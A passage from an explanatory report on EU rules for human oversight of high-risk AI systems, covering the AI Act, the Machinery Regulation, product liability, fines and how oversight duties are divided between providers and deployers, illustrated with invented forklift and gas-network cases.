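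#### What the driver could have done

The driver could have slowed down before the stack of boxes, and needed to brake without waiting for the system. At 10 km/h, waiting half a second to see whether the AI brakes adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. Training should therefore teach drivers to brake as if the system were not there. Drivers should also keep practising this, because an automatic brake that nearly always works gives them little reason to maintain the habit.

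The driver has full authority to press the brake and needs no technical knowledge to do so. However, the driver may not have enough time, and training cannot reduce reaction time to zero. For this hazard, the maker's design and the operator's traffic rules protect the colleague more reliably than the driver's skill does.

#### What happens after the near miss

If the system counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation requires that it be able to record data on its safety decisions and that the data be kept for a year. The data are kept only to prove to a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. The rule gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see the data, but the warehouse operator could ask for access in the purchase contract.

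The maker may also never hear about the near miss, because the Machinery Regulation, unlike Article 26 of the AI Act, does not require the operator to report dangers to the maker. The delegated act must reflect the maker's duty to monitor its products after the sale, but the maker will struggle to learn about rare misses unless its customers report them.

### Predictive maintenance and quality inspection

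Most AI in factories poses little danger. CECIMO (2023), the European association of machine tool makers, gives predictive maintenance and quality control as typical uses. In predictive maintenance, sensors measure vibration, temperature and power consumption, and software checks the readings for signs that a part will soon fail. Staff can then replace the part during a quiet period. In visual quality inspection, a camera system checks products for defects.

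Predictive maintenance systems normally fall outside the high-risk category because their mistakes mainly cost money. A false alarm may lead staff to replace a good bearing, and a missed fault may stop production for a day.

They are also easier to oversee. A technician can examine the bearing before replacing it. An inspector can check 50 of the parts that the camera passed and hold back the whole batch if several are defective. Both use skills that a factory already needs, and both have time to think, whereas the forklift driver has about a second. Human oversight is therefore most practical for systems for which the law seldom requires it.

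A system's purpose can determine whether it is a safety component. The European Commission counts detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function, so the same vibration software could be an efficiency tool when it monitors a cutting spindle and a safety component when it monitors a crane's brakes.

A supplier may also turn a predictive maintenance product into a safety component by advertising that it recognises safety hazards before they occur, which is one of the benefits CECIMO cites when promoting the technology. The product would be high-risk only if it also met the third-party assessment condition.

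Quality inspection can be harder to classify. A camera that looks for cracks in car brake discs would probably stay outside the machinery rules, because it is part of the production line, not of the car, and a missed crack does not make the line more dangerous for the people working on it. The wording leaves room for argument, though, because the 2026 amendment excludes quality control only where it concerns aspects unrelated to safety, and cracked brake discs are clearly a safety matter.

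CECIMO also describes AI systems that adjust a machine tool's cutting speed in real time to improve efficiency. A badly chosen speed could shatter the tool and throw fragments at the operator. If the machine's enclosure reliably contains the fragments, the AI system's mistake is much less likely to endanger anyone, and the enclosure does more for safety than a person overseeing the cutting speed would.

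### Why machine builders wanted the change

Machine builders complained mainly that two laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, would regulate the same machine. *Simplification Priorities for the Digital Omnibus* (2025), from the association CECIMO, warned of duplicate assessments and conflicting definitions. The two laws do define "safety component" differently. Only the Machinery Regulation requires that a safety component be sold separately and that the machine be able to function without it or with an ordinary component in its place.

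Khubbeeva and Pühl added that notified bodies in sectors such as machinery were already at capacity. They expected firms to depend on up to 35 harmonised standards, each typically taking at least a year to implement. BDI wanted to merge the two sections of Annex I and apply the Section B approach to every product. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the Commission had already proposed moving medical devices to Section B, and argued that machinery faced similar problems. In the Omnibus, lawmakers moved only machinery to Section B.

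Machine builders also stressed that many of them are small. CECIMO represents about 1,500 firms with some 150,000 employees in total, and more than 80% of the firms are small or medium-sized. In 2023 it warned that the technical expertise to build AI into machine tools "may not be available in-house", so firms might have to hire specialists or work with outside experts.

In manufacturing, providers may not always have the expertise that deployers lack. CECIMO's 2025 paper gives the example of a firm that buys an AI module, installs it in a computer-controlled machine tool and sells the machine under its own name. Under the AI Act, that firm would be the provider, even if it did not know how the developer had trained the module. CECIMO asked lawmakers to distinguish developers from firms that integrate their systems, and to make developers responsible for monitoring, incident reports and updates.

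Moving machinery to Section B does not solve this problem, because the firm is still the manufacturer of the whole machine. It may make the problem worse, because Article 25(4) of the AI Act no longer applies to AI in machinery, and the delegated act does not have to reflect it. That article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If the supplier sells the module separately as a safety component, it has its own duties as a manufacturer. Otherwise, the machine builder has to negotiate for the information, which could be difficult for a firm of 100 people buying from a large AI company.

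### The unions' objections

ETUC officials argue in Social Europe that the change was unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. They have a point, since a manufacturer could include AI risks in its existing risk and quality management. The Commission also said in its draft guidelines, written before the change, that these arrangements let firms comply with both laws within a single framework.

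DIGITALEUROPE replies that assessment bodies approved under product safety law were not automatically equipped or willing to seek a second approval under the AI Act, and that nobody knew how the new AI standards would fit with existing product standards. Combining the paperwork would not have created more assessors. Moving machinery to Section B does not create more either, because notified bodies still have to assess self-evolving safety systems under the Machinery Regulation.

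The unions also fear that the delegated act will weaken the safeguards. Until new machinery standards exist, makers that follow the AI Act's standards will be presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. The ETUC officials object that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They are right, and the Commission has not yet added the requirements for high-risk AI.

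Lawmakers did set a minimum, however, by requiring the Commission to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. BDI and DIGITALEUROPE want no sector rule to go beyond the Act. Sector rules that faithfully carry over the provider's duties could therefore satisfy both lawmakers and the two associations.

A year earlier, in November 2025, ETUC had taken a more favourable view of the Machinery Regulation, saying that it "sufficiently lays out the requirements" for machines with self-evolving safety systems. ETUC was replying to the four associations, which had asked to postpone outside assessment of these systems until at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide settled what the term meant. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* identifies the four as representing makers of construction, machine tool, garden and material-handling equipment. ETUC said that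 the guide had no reliable completion date, and that notified bodies could be accredited without harmonised standards if they had competent staff and demonstrated their methods on test models.

By August 2026, the ETUC officials were writing that the regulation contained no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the Act's. That is fair for matters such as training data quality, but the officials overlook the existing rules on self-evolving machines. The associations dropped their request on AI in March 2026 without giving a reason. Outside assessment is still due to begin on 20 January 2027.

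The ETUC officials want responsibility to stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy AI, not pass to the workers who work alongside it. The delegated act covers only manufacturers. If the Commission transfers only the provisions on its list, warehouse operators will have no equivalent of the AI Act's duties to assign competent overseers and to tell workers before introducing a high-risk system. National governments could add such duties, because Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect people using machinery, as long as those rules do not allow changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation.

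## Who answers when oversight fails?

When an overseer accepts a wrong output and somebody is injured, the injured person can usually seek compensation from the system's provider, its deployer or both. The provider is liable if the system was defective. The deployer is usually liable only if it or its staff were careless.

Suppose in 2029 the gas company's system mistakes a real pressure drop for a faulty sensor and recommends leaving a valve open. The controller has already handled dozens of false alarms on this shift and approves the recommendation within seconds. Gas from the street main seeps into a house and explodes, injuring a resident. A second sensor on the same pipe had recorded the drop, but the supplier's screen did not show that reading. The company bought the system in 2028, so the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

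### Fines under the AI Act

Under Article 99 of the Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the supplier can be fined if it breached its duties as provider, which include designing the system for oversight. The gas company can be fined if it breached Article 26. The maximum fine for either is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, and since July 2026 this has also applied to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

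| Firm | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas distributor | €20 million | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| Firm too large for the lower maximum | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Large utility | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

The fine is for breaching a duty, not for the accident. If the gas company gave the job to a trained controller with enough time and authority, one missed leak does not put it in breach of Article 26. If it put an untrained person on the shift, an authority could fine it even if nobody was hurt. When setting the amount, the authority considers the harm, any negligence, the firm's precautions and whether the firm itself reported the breach. Each country decides how far public bodies can be fined, so a town that runs its own gas network might pay nothing.

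The resident receives none of this money. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the Act gives individuals little beyond a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation, and that the second right does not cover infrastructure systems. The resident therefore has to seek compensation under liability law.

### The provider's liability for a defective product

Manufacturers in the EU have long been liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), makes clear that software is a product too, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet.

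Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after 8 December. Many are late. In September, Baird (2026) counted three states that had finished and twelve with draft laws. Germany's new law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

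The Directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A firm that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, which would include a grid operator that builds its own control-room tool. If the supplier is outside the EU, the resident can also sue the importer. The gas company only uses the system, so it is not liable under the Directive unless it has substantially modified the system. Gas is a product too, but the gas in this case was not defective.

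The resident can claim for injuries and for damage to the house. The Directive does not cover property used only for business, and discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough for a claim. If the system had instead closed the valve by mistake and cost a restaurant an evening's takings, the restaurant could not claim under the Directive. A job applicant wrongly rejected by recruitment software could not claim under it either.

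#### When is the system defective?

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, a court must consider its failure to do so when deciding whether it is defective. The shut-off system failed to prevent harm, but the public can hardly expect it to detect every leak. The resident has a better argument that the missing sensor reading would have given the controller a chance to notice the mistake. The supplier may reply that a better product does not by itself make an existing one defective, and the Directive supports that reply.

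Under Article 13 of the Directive, if a defect and a mistake by a third party, such as the controller, together cause the damage, the supplier's liability to the injured person is not reduced. If the system was not defective, the supplier owes nothing under the Directive.

An injured overseer is in a weaker position. If a forklift driver is hurt because an AI brake failed and the driver reacted carelessly, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

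#### How the Directive eases the burden of proof

The resident must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although most of the evidence is in the supplier's hands. The Directive helps in several ways:

- Once the resident has made a plausible case, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective.
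- The court also presumes a defect if the resident shows that the system broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the resident need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The resident does not have to explain how the AI works.

The supplier can rebut each presumption. The second makes Article 14 of the AI Act relevant to compensation claims, because a screen that made effective oversight impossible would breach a safety requirement. The resident may still struggle to prove this, since Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". A harmonised standard would give the court a more definite test to apply, but it would also help a supplier that had followed it.

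The supplier has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. The defence would be hard to use here, because a test with one failed and one working sensor would probably have exposed the defect.

### Can demanding instructions protect the provider?

Suppose the manual told controllers to check every recommendation against the raw data from all nearby sensors. At ten minutes a check and 240 recommendations a shift, nobody could have done this. The supplier might still argue that the accident happened only because the controller ignored the manual.

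This argument should fail against the resident. Under the Directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes that machinery users make through "a lack of concentration". Such lapses are easy to foresee in AI oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

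However, courts must consider realistic instructions when they judge whether a product is defective. Control room staff can follow a warning to switch the system off during pipe repairs, for example, and that warning could help the supplier if the company ignored it.

Unrealistic instructions may protect the supplier better against the gas company. Article 26 requires the company to follow the instructions, and the purchase contract may make it pay for accidents that happen when it does not. The company could answer that the supplier knew how many recommendations the system produced and how long a check took. The company would be safer if, before buying, it asked the supplier to state how many recommendations one controller can properly check in an hour.

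### The deployer's duty of care

The resident can also sue the gas company under national tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, which differs between countries. In an ordinary negligence claim, the resident has to show that the company or its controller failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury.

According to Verfassungsblog, courts can use the duties in the AI Act as benchmarks for reasonable care. A company that gave its controller no training on the system, or two minutes for a ten-minute check, would struggle to argue that it had been careful. Courts would lose part of this benchmark if deployers' monitoring duties were deleted from the Act, which some people propose because tort law already imposes them. Article 26 no longer applies to AI in machinery, so for forklifts courts already lack this benchmark and would have to rely on workplace safety law.

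The company may have to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. In France, employers are generally liable for the mistakes their employees make at work. In Germany, an employer can avoid this kind of tort liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, which makes training records valuable in court. But under a special German rule for pipelines, the operator of a gas main is liable for injuries from escaping gas without proof of fault, up to fixed limits and with some exceptions. The resident could therefore probably recover some compensation in Germany whether or not the controller was careless.

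### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make negligence claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused the harm. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* adds that an updated version from July 2024 increased the responsibility of deployers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

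The resident would have gained most in a claim against the gas company. The Product Liability Directive can require the supplier to disclose its test results, but it gives the resident no right to the gas company's shift rosters and training records, so the resident depends on national rules of procedure to obtain them.

The proposal might not have helped in this case, though. Verfassungsblog points out that the proposal's recital 15 suggested excluding damage "caused by a human assessment" where the AI only gave a person information or a recommendation. The controller approved a recommendation, so the company could have argued that the proposal did not apply. According to Verfassungsblog, courts could have avoided this result by finding that a human assessment does not cause the damage if the AI's output substantially shaped that assessment. Approval within seconds would be a good example.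 If the system had operated the valve on its own, the exclusion would not have been an obstacle.

Politicians still disagree about the withdrawal. Euronews reported that Axel Voss, the centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". The Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. In October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's answer does not help the resident, because the Act provides for fines, not compensation.

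In 2020, the Parliament had proposed a stricter rule that would make operators of high-risk AI liable without fault. The resident would then not have to argue about the controller's conduct. Verfassungsblog warns that such a rule could be disproportionate for users who are not experts. A small distributor would have to pay for its supplier's mistakes unless it could recover the money.

### How contracts move the cost

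The supplier cannot limit by contract what it owes the resident under the Product Liability Directive, but it can agree with the gas company on which of them ultimately bears the cost. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example from banking, where JPMorgan's terms make the client bear the losses from the bank's AI agent.

Suppose the resident's claim is worth €2 million, and the contract caps the supplier's liability towards the gas company at one year's licence fee, €100,000. If the resident successfully sues the company, the company can recover at most €100,000 from the supplier and must pay the other €1.9 million itself. If the resident successfully sues the supplier instead, the supplier pays the €2 million. It may then try to recover the money from the company, for instance under a clause that makes the company pay for accidents caused by ignoring the instructions. Unless national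 law overrides these terms, how much each company ends up paying could depend on which one the resident sued.

A large utility can refuse such terms, but a small distributor may have to accept them. It would then bear much of the cost of a badly designed screen it could not change.

Contracts could also reward good oversight, particularly when a firm buys it as a service. The customer cannot easily tell whether the outside overseers would catch an error, because skilled and unskilled teams look the same on a quiet night. In Bauer's model, the service company shows its confidence by promising to pay if its oversight fails. Since the customer can prove only some failures, full compensation on average requires:

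payment ≥ loss / probability of proving the failure

If a failure costs €1 million and the customer can prove half of such failures, the promised payment must be at least €2 million. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment larger than the actual loss. English law allows such a payment if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, but Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has accepted preserving oversight skill as such an interest. The promise is also worth no more than the service company and its insurer can pay, and some insurers began excluding generative AI in January 2026. The model is theoretical, but it gives customers a reason not to treat a small penalty clause as proof of good oversight.

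### The moral crumple zone

After the explosion, human error will be the simplest explanation, because the log will show that a named controller approved the recommendation. It may not show how tired the controller was, or that the screen left out the second sensor.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A "moral crumple zone" describes how a person can be blamed for an automated system's action despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone, as EPIC explains, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

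The Act's requirement that overseers have competence and authority should reduce this risk, because a person with real control can fairly bear some responsibility. But the requirement could increase the risk if a firm meets it only on paper. The controller's certificate and job description would then serve as evidence that the controller should have prevented the accident, even if the workload made that impossible.

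Blame can fall on the overseer, as it did after a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against their growing complacency. Elish's idea fits this case only partly, since the driver could have braked if she had been watching the road. But the company had given her a monotonous task in which people predictably lose attention.

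### Does the overseer face liability or discipline?

Article 99 provides for fines on providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain. The controller is none of these, because it is the company that uses the system under its own authority. The controller is not a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive either.

Tort law may make the controller personally liable for negligence, but the resident will normally prefer to sue the company, which has more money and probably insurance. Many countries also limit employees' liability. French courts generally do not hold employees liable to outsiders for mistakes made within the scope of their job. German courts limit what an employer can recover from an employee, who pays nothing for slight negligence but may have to pay most or all of the loss for gross negligence. Criminal law protects employees less, since a careless act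 that injures somebody can be an offence even if it was part of the job.

Discipline is probably the more common risk. The AI Act does not prevent an employer from warning or dismissing an overseer who missed an error or shut off the gas unnecessarily. But it lets member states keep or adopt rules that protect workers better, and it allows collective agreements to do the same. A works agreement could, for example, rule out discipline for overrides made in good faith.

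To judge fairly whether the controller was careless, the company could give its other controllers the same case, on the same screen and with the same workload. If they missed it 40% of the time, dismissing the controller who was on duty would do little for safety, because the replacement would probably miss many such cases too. A controller who approved recommendations while watching a film, however, would be careless.

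### What each party gains from skill and design

Product liability gives the provider a good reason to improve its design, because neither a warning nor the controller's mistake excuses a defective system. This incentive is strongest where a failure could injure people. A provider of recruitment software faces no such claims for unfair rejections, so fines and discrimination law matter more to it.

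The fine gives the gas company a reason to train its controllers, but it may not be enough on its own. If proper training costs a small distributor €50,000 a year and the maximum fine is €600,000, training pays for itself only if skipping it brings at least a one-in-twelve chance of the maximum fine each year. The risk of a large compensation claim adds to the incentive, but insurance weakens this effect unless the insurer charges less when staff are well trained.

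A company may also gain more legal protection from its controllers' certificates than their skill justifies, because certificates are easier to show than skill.

Measuring that skill can even create legal risk for the company. If a test shows that controllers miss 40% of planted leaks and the company changes nothing, the resident's lawyer could use the result to show negligence. Without the test, no such record would exist. Article 99 still gives the company some reason to test, because authorities must consider its precautions when setting a fine. Testing also lets the company correct problems before anyone is hurt.

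## Is it better for providers to specify oversight and deployers to carry it out?

For most high-risk systems, it is probably better for providers to specify oversight and deployers to carry it out, as long as the provider first builds in the safeguards it can and the deployer is free to add its own measures. This division works less well when the provider knows little about how its customers will use the system, as is often the case with AI agents, which choose their own steps.

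### The case for the division

A good oversight rule combines the provider's knowledge of the system with the deployer's knowledge of the site. The gas company's supplier knows from its tests that its shut-off system misreads the pressure while a crew is repairing a pipe. The control room might need months to discover this weakness by itself, but it knows which pipes are under repair on a given night, which the supplier does not. The supplier therefore writes the rule that controllers must run a section manually during repairs, and the control room applies it to the right section.

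The division also reduces the skill that deployers need. Whoever devises an oversight measure has to know how the model fails, how often, and what evidence would reveal a failure. Carrying out a well-written measure takes much less knowledge. If 200 gas companies buy the same system, one team at the provider can devise the measures for all of them, and a small gas company does not have to hire an AI specialist to repeat the work.

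This division of duties also helps inspectors, who can ask whether the supplier's measure would work if people followed it, and then whether the gas company followed it. If both firms shared every task, each could more easily blame the other.

These arguments are weaker if "specify" means only "write down". Article 14(3) currently lets the provider either build an oversight measure into the system or leave it to the deployer. If the law allowed only the second option, controllers would have to do by hand what software could do for them.

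### What industry asked for in 2021

The Commission's 2021 proposal put most duties on providers, and several industry associations objected. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) wrote that many of the duties "can in practice only be managed by the entity in control", meaning the user (now called the deployer). It argued that a provider "cannot reasonably foresee all potential uses of the system" or the data that customers will feed into it. It listed oversight among the requirements that raised similar problems, and asked lawmakers to let firms divide the duties by contract.

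DIGITALEUROPE based its argument on users' control of the system and did not claim that they had people with the skills to oversee it. A gas company, for example, can switch its system off at any moment but may not know when it should.

In comments on the proposal sent to the Council of the EU (2021), Belgium asked whether firms could settle by contract who must reduce a risk and who must act after damage. It warned that such contracts might shift all the responsibilities to the user.

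ZVEI (2021), the association of German electrical and electronics manufacturers, wanted lawmakers to remove users from the AI Act. It argued that a law on placing products on the market should not regulate how people use them. It also wanted the provider's duties to apply "only as far as the providers actually exercise control". With both changes, once the supplier had handed over the shut-off system and lost control of it, the Act would have required nobody to oversee it, although other safety laws might have.

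Orgalim (2022), which represents Europe's engineering and technology industries, called Article 14 "problematic" for factories and farms, where it said AI was mainly used in driverless machines. It proposed requiring oversight only where the risk analysis under product safety law showed a need for it. That is reasonable for some machines, because a person who watches a driverless tractor all day may protect bystanders less well than a sensor that stops it.

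Orgalim also wanted the high-risk category to exclude systems that only make recommendations, though its case was weaker. It argued that such a system cannot do harm until a person acts on its output, and that the person has a duty not to apply a risky recommendation. But people often fail to recognise risky recommendations, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment did, and the proposal would have left providers with no duty under the Act to help people notice them.

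*Human Oversight*, an unsigned commentary on the 2021 proposal, raised the opposite concern, that overseers could shift responsibility to the system's designers by claiming that Article 14 did not apply to overseers. The final Act largely addresses this by giving deployers their own duties in Article 26, though it still imposes none on the individual overseer.

### Can the provider foresee how customers will use the system?

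Jungheinrich, a German maker of forklifts and warehouse equipment, said in an interview for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) that "the provider is not able to give the deployer all the information" because the provider does not know what the deployer will use the system for. Jungheinrich called this "a chicken-and-egg problem". The deployer needs the information to plan its use, but the provider needs that plan to know what information to give.

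Hacker and colleagues carried out 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. Participants came from large and small companies, both providers and deployers, and from civil society organisations. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it. The researchers chose participants to get a range of views, so the study can show what problems firms report but not how common those problems are.

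The chicken-and-egg problem is less serious for most high-risk systems than it sounds. Interviewees raised it mainly about general-purpose AI models, which firms adapt to their own needs. The provider of a high-risk system normally states its intended purpose, and has to plan only for that purpose and for foreseeable misuse. A gas company that connected its shut-off system to the valves of a chemical plant might become the provider itself.

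Even when the purpose is fixed, the risks differ between sites. The provider knows that its customers will use the system to close gas valves, but not that one of them keeps its pressure sensors in an underground chamber that floods. The Act could deal with this by requiring the deployer to check the provider's list of measures against its own site before first use, and by giving the provider a fixed time to respond to any gap the deployer reports.

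#### When the provider does not know its own system

Some providers, such as machine builders without in-house AI expertise, lack the knowledge needed to specify oversight. A small legal technology firm told Hacker and colleagues that with open-source models "we have no real insight into how they were trained". Such a provider cannot say much about how its system will fail, so the oversight measures it specifies may be guesses.

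According to Hacker and colleagues, authorities can penalise a provider and its component suppliers for lacking the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires, but not for cooperating badly under it. They propose requiring the makers of general-purpose models to help when a customer builds a model into a high-risk system, unless the makers have prohibited such uses. The makers would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the model fails, and give reasonable access for testing.

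They also want a firm that has modified a model to be able to run the same inputs through the original. If both versions give the same dangerous answer, the fault probably predates the change. A provider could use such tests to write better oversight measures as well as to defend itself in court.

### Can the deployer do what the provider specifies?

The second objection is that a written measure does not create the skill to carry it out. Whether it needs to depends on how the provider writes it. Compare two instructions for the gas controller:

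- "Compare the reading with the second sensor. If they differ by more than 0.2 bar, keep the valve as it is and call the engineer."
- "Verify that the recommendation is plausible."

A new controller could follow the first measure after a short course. The second leaves the difficult part, deciding what is plausible, entirely to the deployer. Yet the manual would list both as oversight measures, and a provider in a hurry will find the second much easier to write.

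Precise instructions also have a drawback. The first instruction catches only errors that make the two sensors disagree. If both readings are accurate but the model interprets them incorrectly, the controller will follow the instruction and miss the mistake. The provider can therefore reduce the need for skill only for failures it has anticipated. For other failures, the deployer still needs somebody who knows the network.

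*Human oversight done right*, Walter's policy brief on the proposed Act, called for lawmakers to revise Article 14 to acknowledge that people often have difficulty assessing an algorithm's recommendations. It also called for empirical tests of whether human oversight is suitable for preventing harm, which could show which measures are realistic. If a provider's tests show that typical users catch few errors, the provider should build something better or sell only to customers with more skilled staff.

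This would help small deployers more than a general duty to be competent does, because they would know before buying whether their staff could oversee the system. It would also make some products unavailable to them. A gas company that cannot buy the shut-off system, for example, avoids the system's risks but also goes without its protection.

### Will providers pass on work they should do themselves?

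An instruction costs a provider almost nothing to write, whereas an engineering solution can be expensive. The following invented figures show why this matters.

Suppose the supplier could add an automatic comparison of two pressure sensors to its system for €300,000. It could instead tell each customer to have staff make the comparison, which would cost €20,000 per site for training and working time. With 200 sites, customers would pay €4 million in total, more than 13 times the cost of the automatic comparison. The automatic comparison is cheaper for more than 15 sites.

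But at ten of the sites, both sensors sit in the same chamber. When the chamber floods, they give the same wrong reading, so the automatic comparison doesn't detect the error. Only local staff know about the chambers. Suppose each site spends €1,000 looking for such problems, and the ten affected ones then spend €20,000 on a manual check with a separate gauge.

| Arrangement | Supplier pays | Customers pay | Total | Protects the ten sites? |
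|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in comparison only | €300,000 | €0 | €300,000 | No |
| Staff compare the sensors at every site | €0 | €4,000,000 | €4,000,000 | Only if they also use a separate gauge |
| Built-in comparison, a survey of every site, and a manual check at ten | €300,000 | €400,000 | €700,000 | Yes, if the surveys find the problem |

The combination costs less than a fifth as much as manual comparison at every site, and it covers a risk that the supplier could not have known about. If the surveys cost €17,500 per site, however, the two would cost the same.

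Reliability matters as well as cost. If staff at 40% of the 200 sites stop making the comparison properly after a few months, 80 sites lose their protection, and the supplier may never hear of it. Automating the comparison avoids lapses caused by boredom, but a faulty update could disable it at every site on the same day. Tired controllers are unlikely to fail everywhere at once, so a provider may want both automatic and human comparison when a failure would be very dangerous.

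The supplier in this example saves €300,000 by choosing an arrangement that costs everyone else €4 million. Customers could prevent this by comparing the cost of oversight before buying, since each would save money by paying up to €20,000 more for the better product. But a small distributor may not notice the cost until its controllers start work.

The provider is the first to judge which measures are feasible to build in, and deployers normally do not see its reasons. This weakens the usual reply that Article 9 and product liability already push providers towards safer design. A stronger safeguard would require the provider to state, beside each measure in the instructions, why it did not build the measure in and how much working time the measure takes. Deployers could then compare products, and an authority could question a provider that had left 200 firms to do work that one piece of software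 could have done.

### Should deployers still have to monitor?

Hacker and colleagues would reduce the deployer's share by removing the monitoring duties in Article 26 "insofar as they do not add independent regulatory substance". They would keep the duty to report serious incidents and do not propose removing the duty to assign competent overseers.

Their main reason is that tort law already requires anyone who uses a potentially harmful product to take reasonable precautions, including monitoring it. They consider tort law more flexible because it covers every AI system, not only high-risk ones, and adapts to the circumstances. Courts also have decades of experience with it. They doubt that deployers always understand a running system better than its provider does. They also report that one provider said it had to dispel its customers' fear of Article 26, and that an industrial company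 with more than 4,000 software applications complained of an "insane administrative effort".

The interviews support the proposal only weakly, though the fear may be real. The provider was discussing the duties to use suitable data and follow the instructions, not the duty to monitor. The industrial company expected almost all its applications to contain AI soon, but Article 26 covers only the high-risk ones. Hacker and colleagues note that their proposals draw on their own professional judgement and may go beyond what interviewees said.

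Their legal argument has gaps as well. They concede that public authorities do not enforce tort law. If a gas company ignores its AI system, an authority can fine it before anyone is hurt, whereas an injured person can normally sue only after the injury. Rejected job applicants may not know that an AI system was involved.

A 2013 German judgment against Google over defamatory search suggestions has been cited to show that tort law can work as oversight. The court required Google to act once it learned of a violation, but not to check every suggestion in advance. The judgment therefore supports a duty to respond to complaints more than a duty to look for problems.

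Keeping the reporting duty without the monitoring duty would also make reports less useful, because a company that does not monitor its system will find fewer incidents. Tort law differs between member states, so the same duty might duplicate national law in one country and fill a gap in another.

Deleting the monitoring duty might achieve less than it seems to. Deployers would still have to follow the instructions for use, and a provider could write monitoring into those. The provider would then decide how much monitoring was required, and the deployer would only have to carry it out. The gas company would have no express duty under the Act to watch for anything the supplier had overlooked. The Digital Omnibus left the monitoring duty in place.

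Interviewees from two regulated industries suggested adding oversight requirements to existing sector rules instead. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software firm, said human oversight was the only "really new" element for companies like hers. The online bank N26 would have preferred lawmakers to put oversight requirements in the existing banking rules. Sector rules could describe overseers' tasks more precisely than Article 26 does, as the certification rules for grid operators show. The risk, as with machinery, is that lawmakers move the provider's duties into sector law and leave out the deployer's.

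### Other ways to divide the work

#### More built-in measures

Lawmakers could require the provider to build in every oversight measure that software or hardware can perform, and let it rely on instructions to the deployer only for the rest. This would help deployers with few skilled staff the most. The provider would have to do most of the work, and the deployer would mainly choose a suitable product and maintain it.

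A strict version of this approach could make systems worse. If the provider has to program a response to every foreseeable problem, the system may stop so often that staff look for ways around it. Built-in measures also handle unusual cases badly. For example, a limit that prevents the system from cutting off a hospital is sensible, except when the leak is inside the hospital. Somebody on site must then have the authority and knowledge to override it.

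#### Oversight run by the provider

The supplier could watch the system for its customers from its own control room. Its specialists know the model and can learn from all 200 sites. If a fault occurs once in 20 years at each site, a single gas company may never see it, but the supplier would see about ten cases a year.

Hacker and colleagues point out that providers are sometimes better placed than deployers to control a system in operation, which supports this arrangement. The arrangement would also satisfy the principle ZVEI put forward in 2021, because the provider would keep both the duty and the control.

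The provider's specialists would still not know about the flooded chamber, and they could not send a technician to it. If the data connection failed during a storm, nobody would be watching. The gas company would need at least one person who could take over, and that person would have had little practice. The company would still have to judge whether the provider's overseers were competent, which is hardest for a company that bought the service because it had no experts.

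#### Shared duties with feedback

Under this arrangement, the provider would propose the measures, the deployer would adapt them to its site, and both would revise them as they learned more. The Act's reporting and monitoring duties already provide some of this feedback, but only after the deployer has started using the system.

Feedback is most useful for rare faults. If only half of the 200 gas companies reported the fault that each sees once in 20 years, the supplier would still learn of about five cases a year. It could then warn all 200, including those that had never seen the fault.

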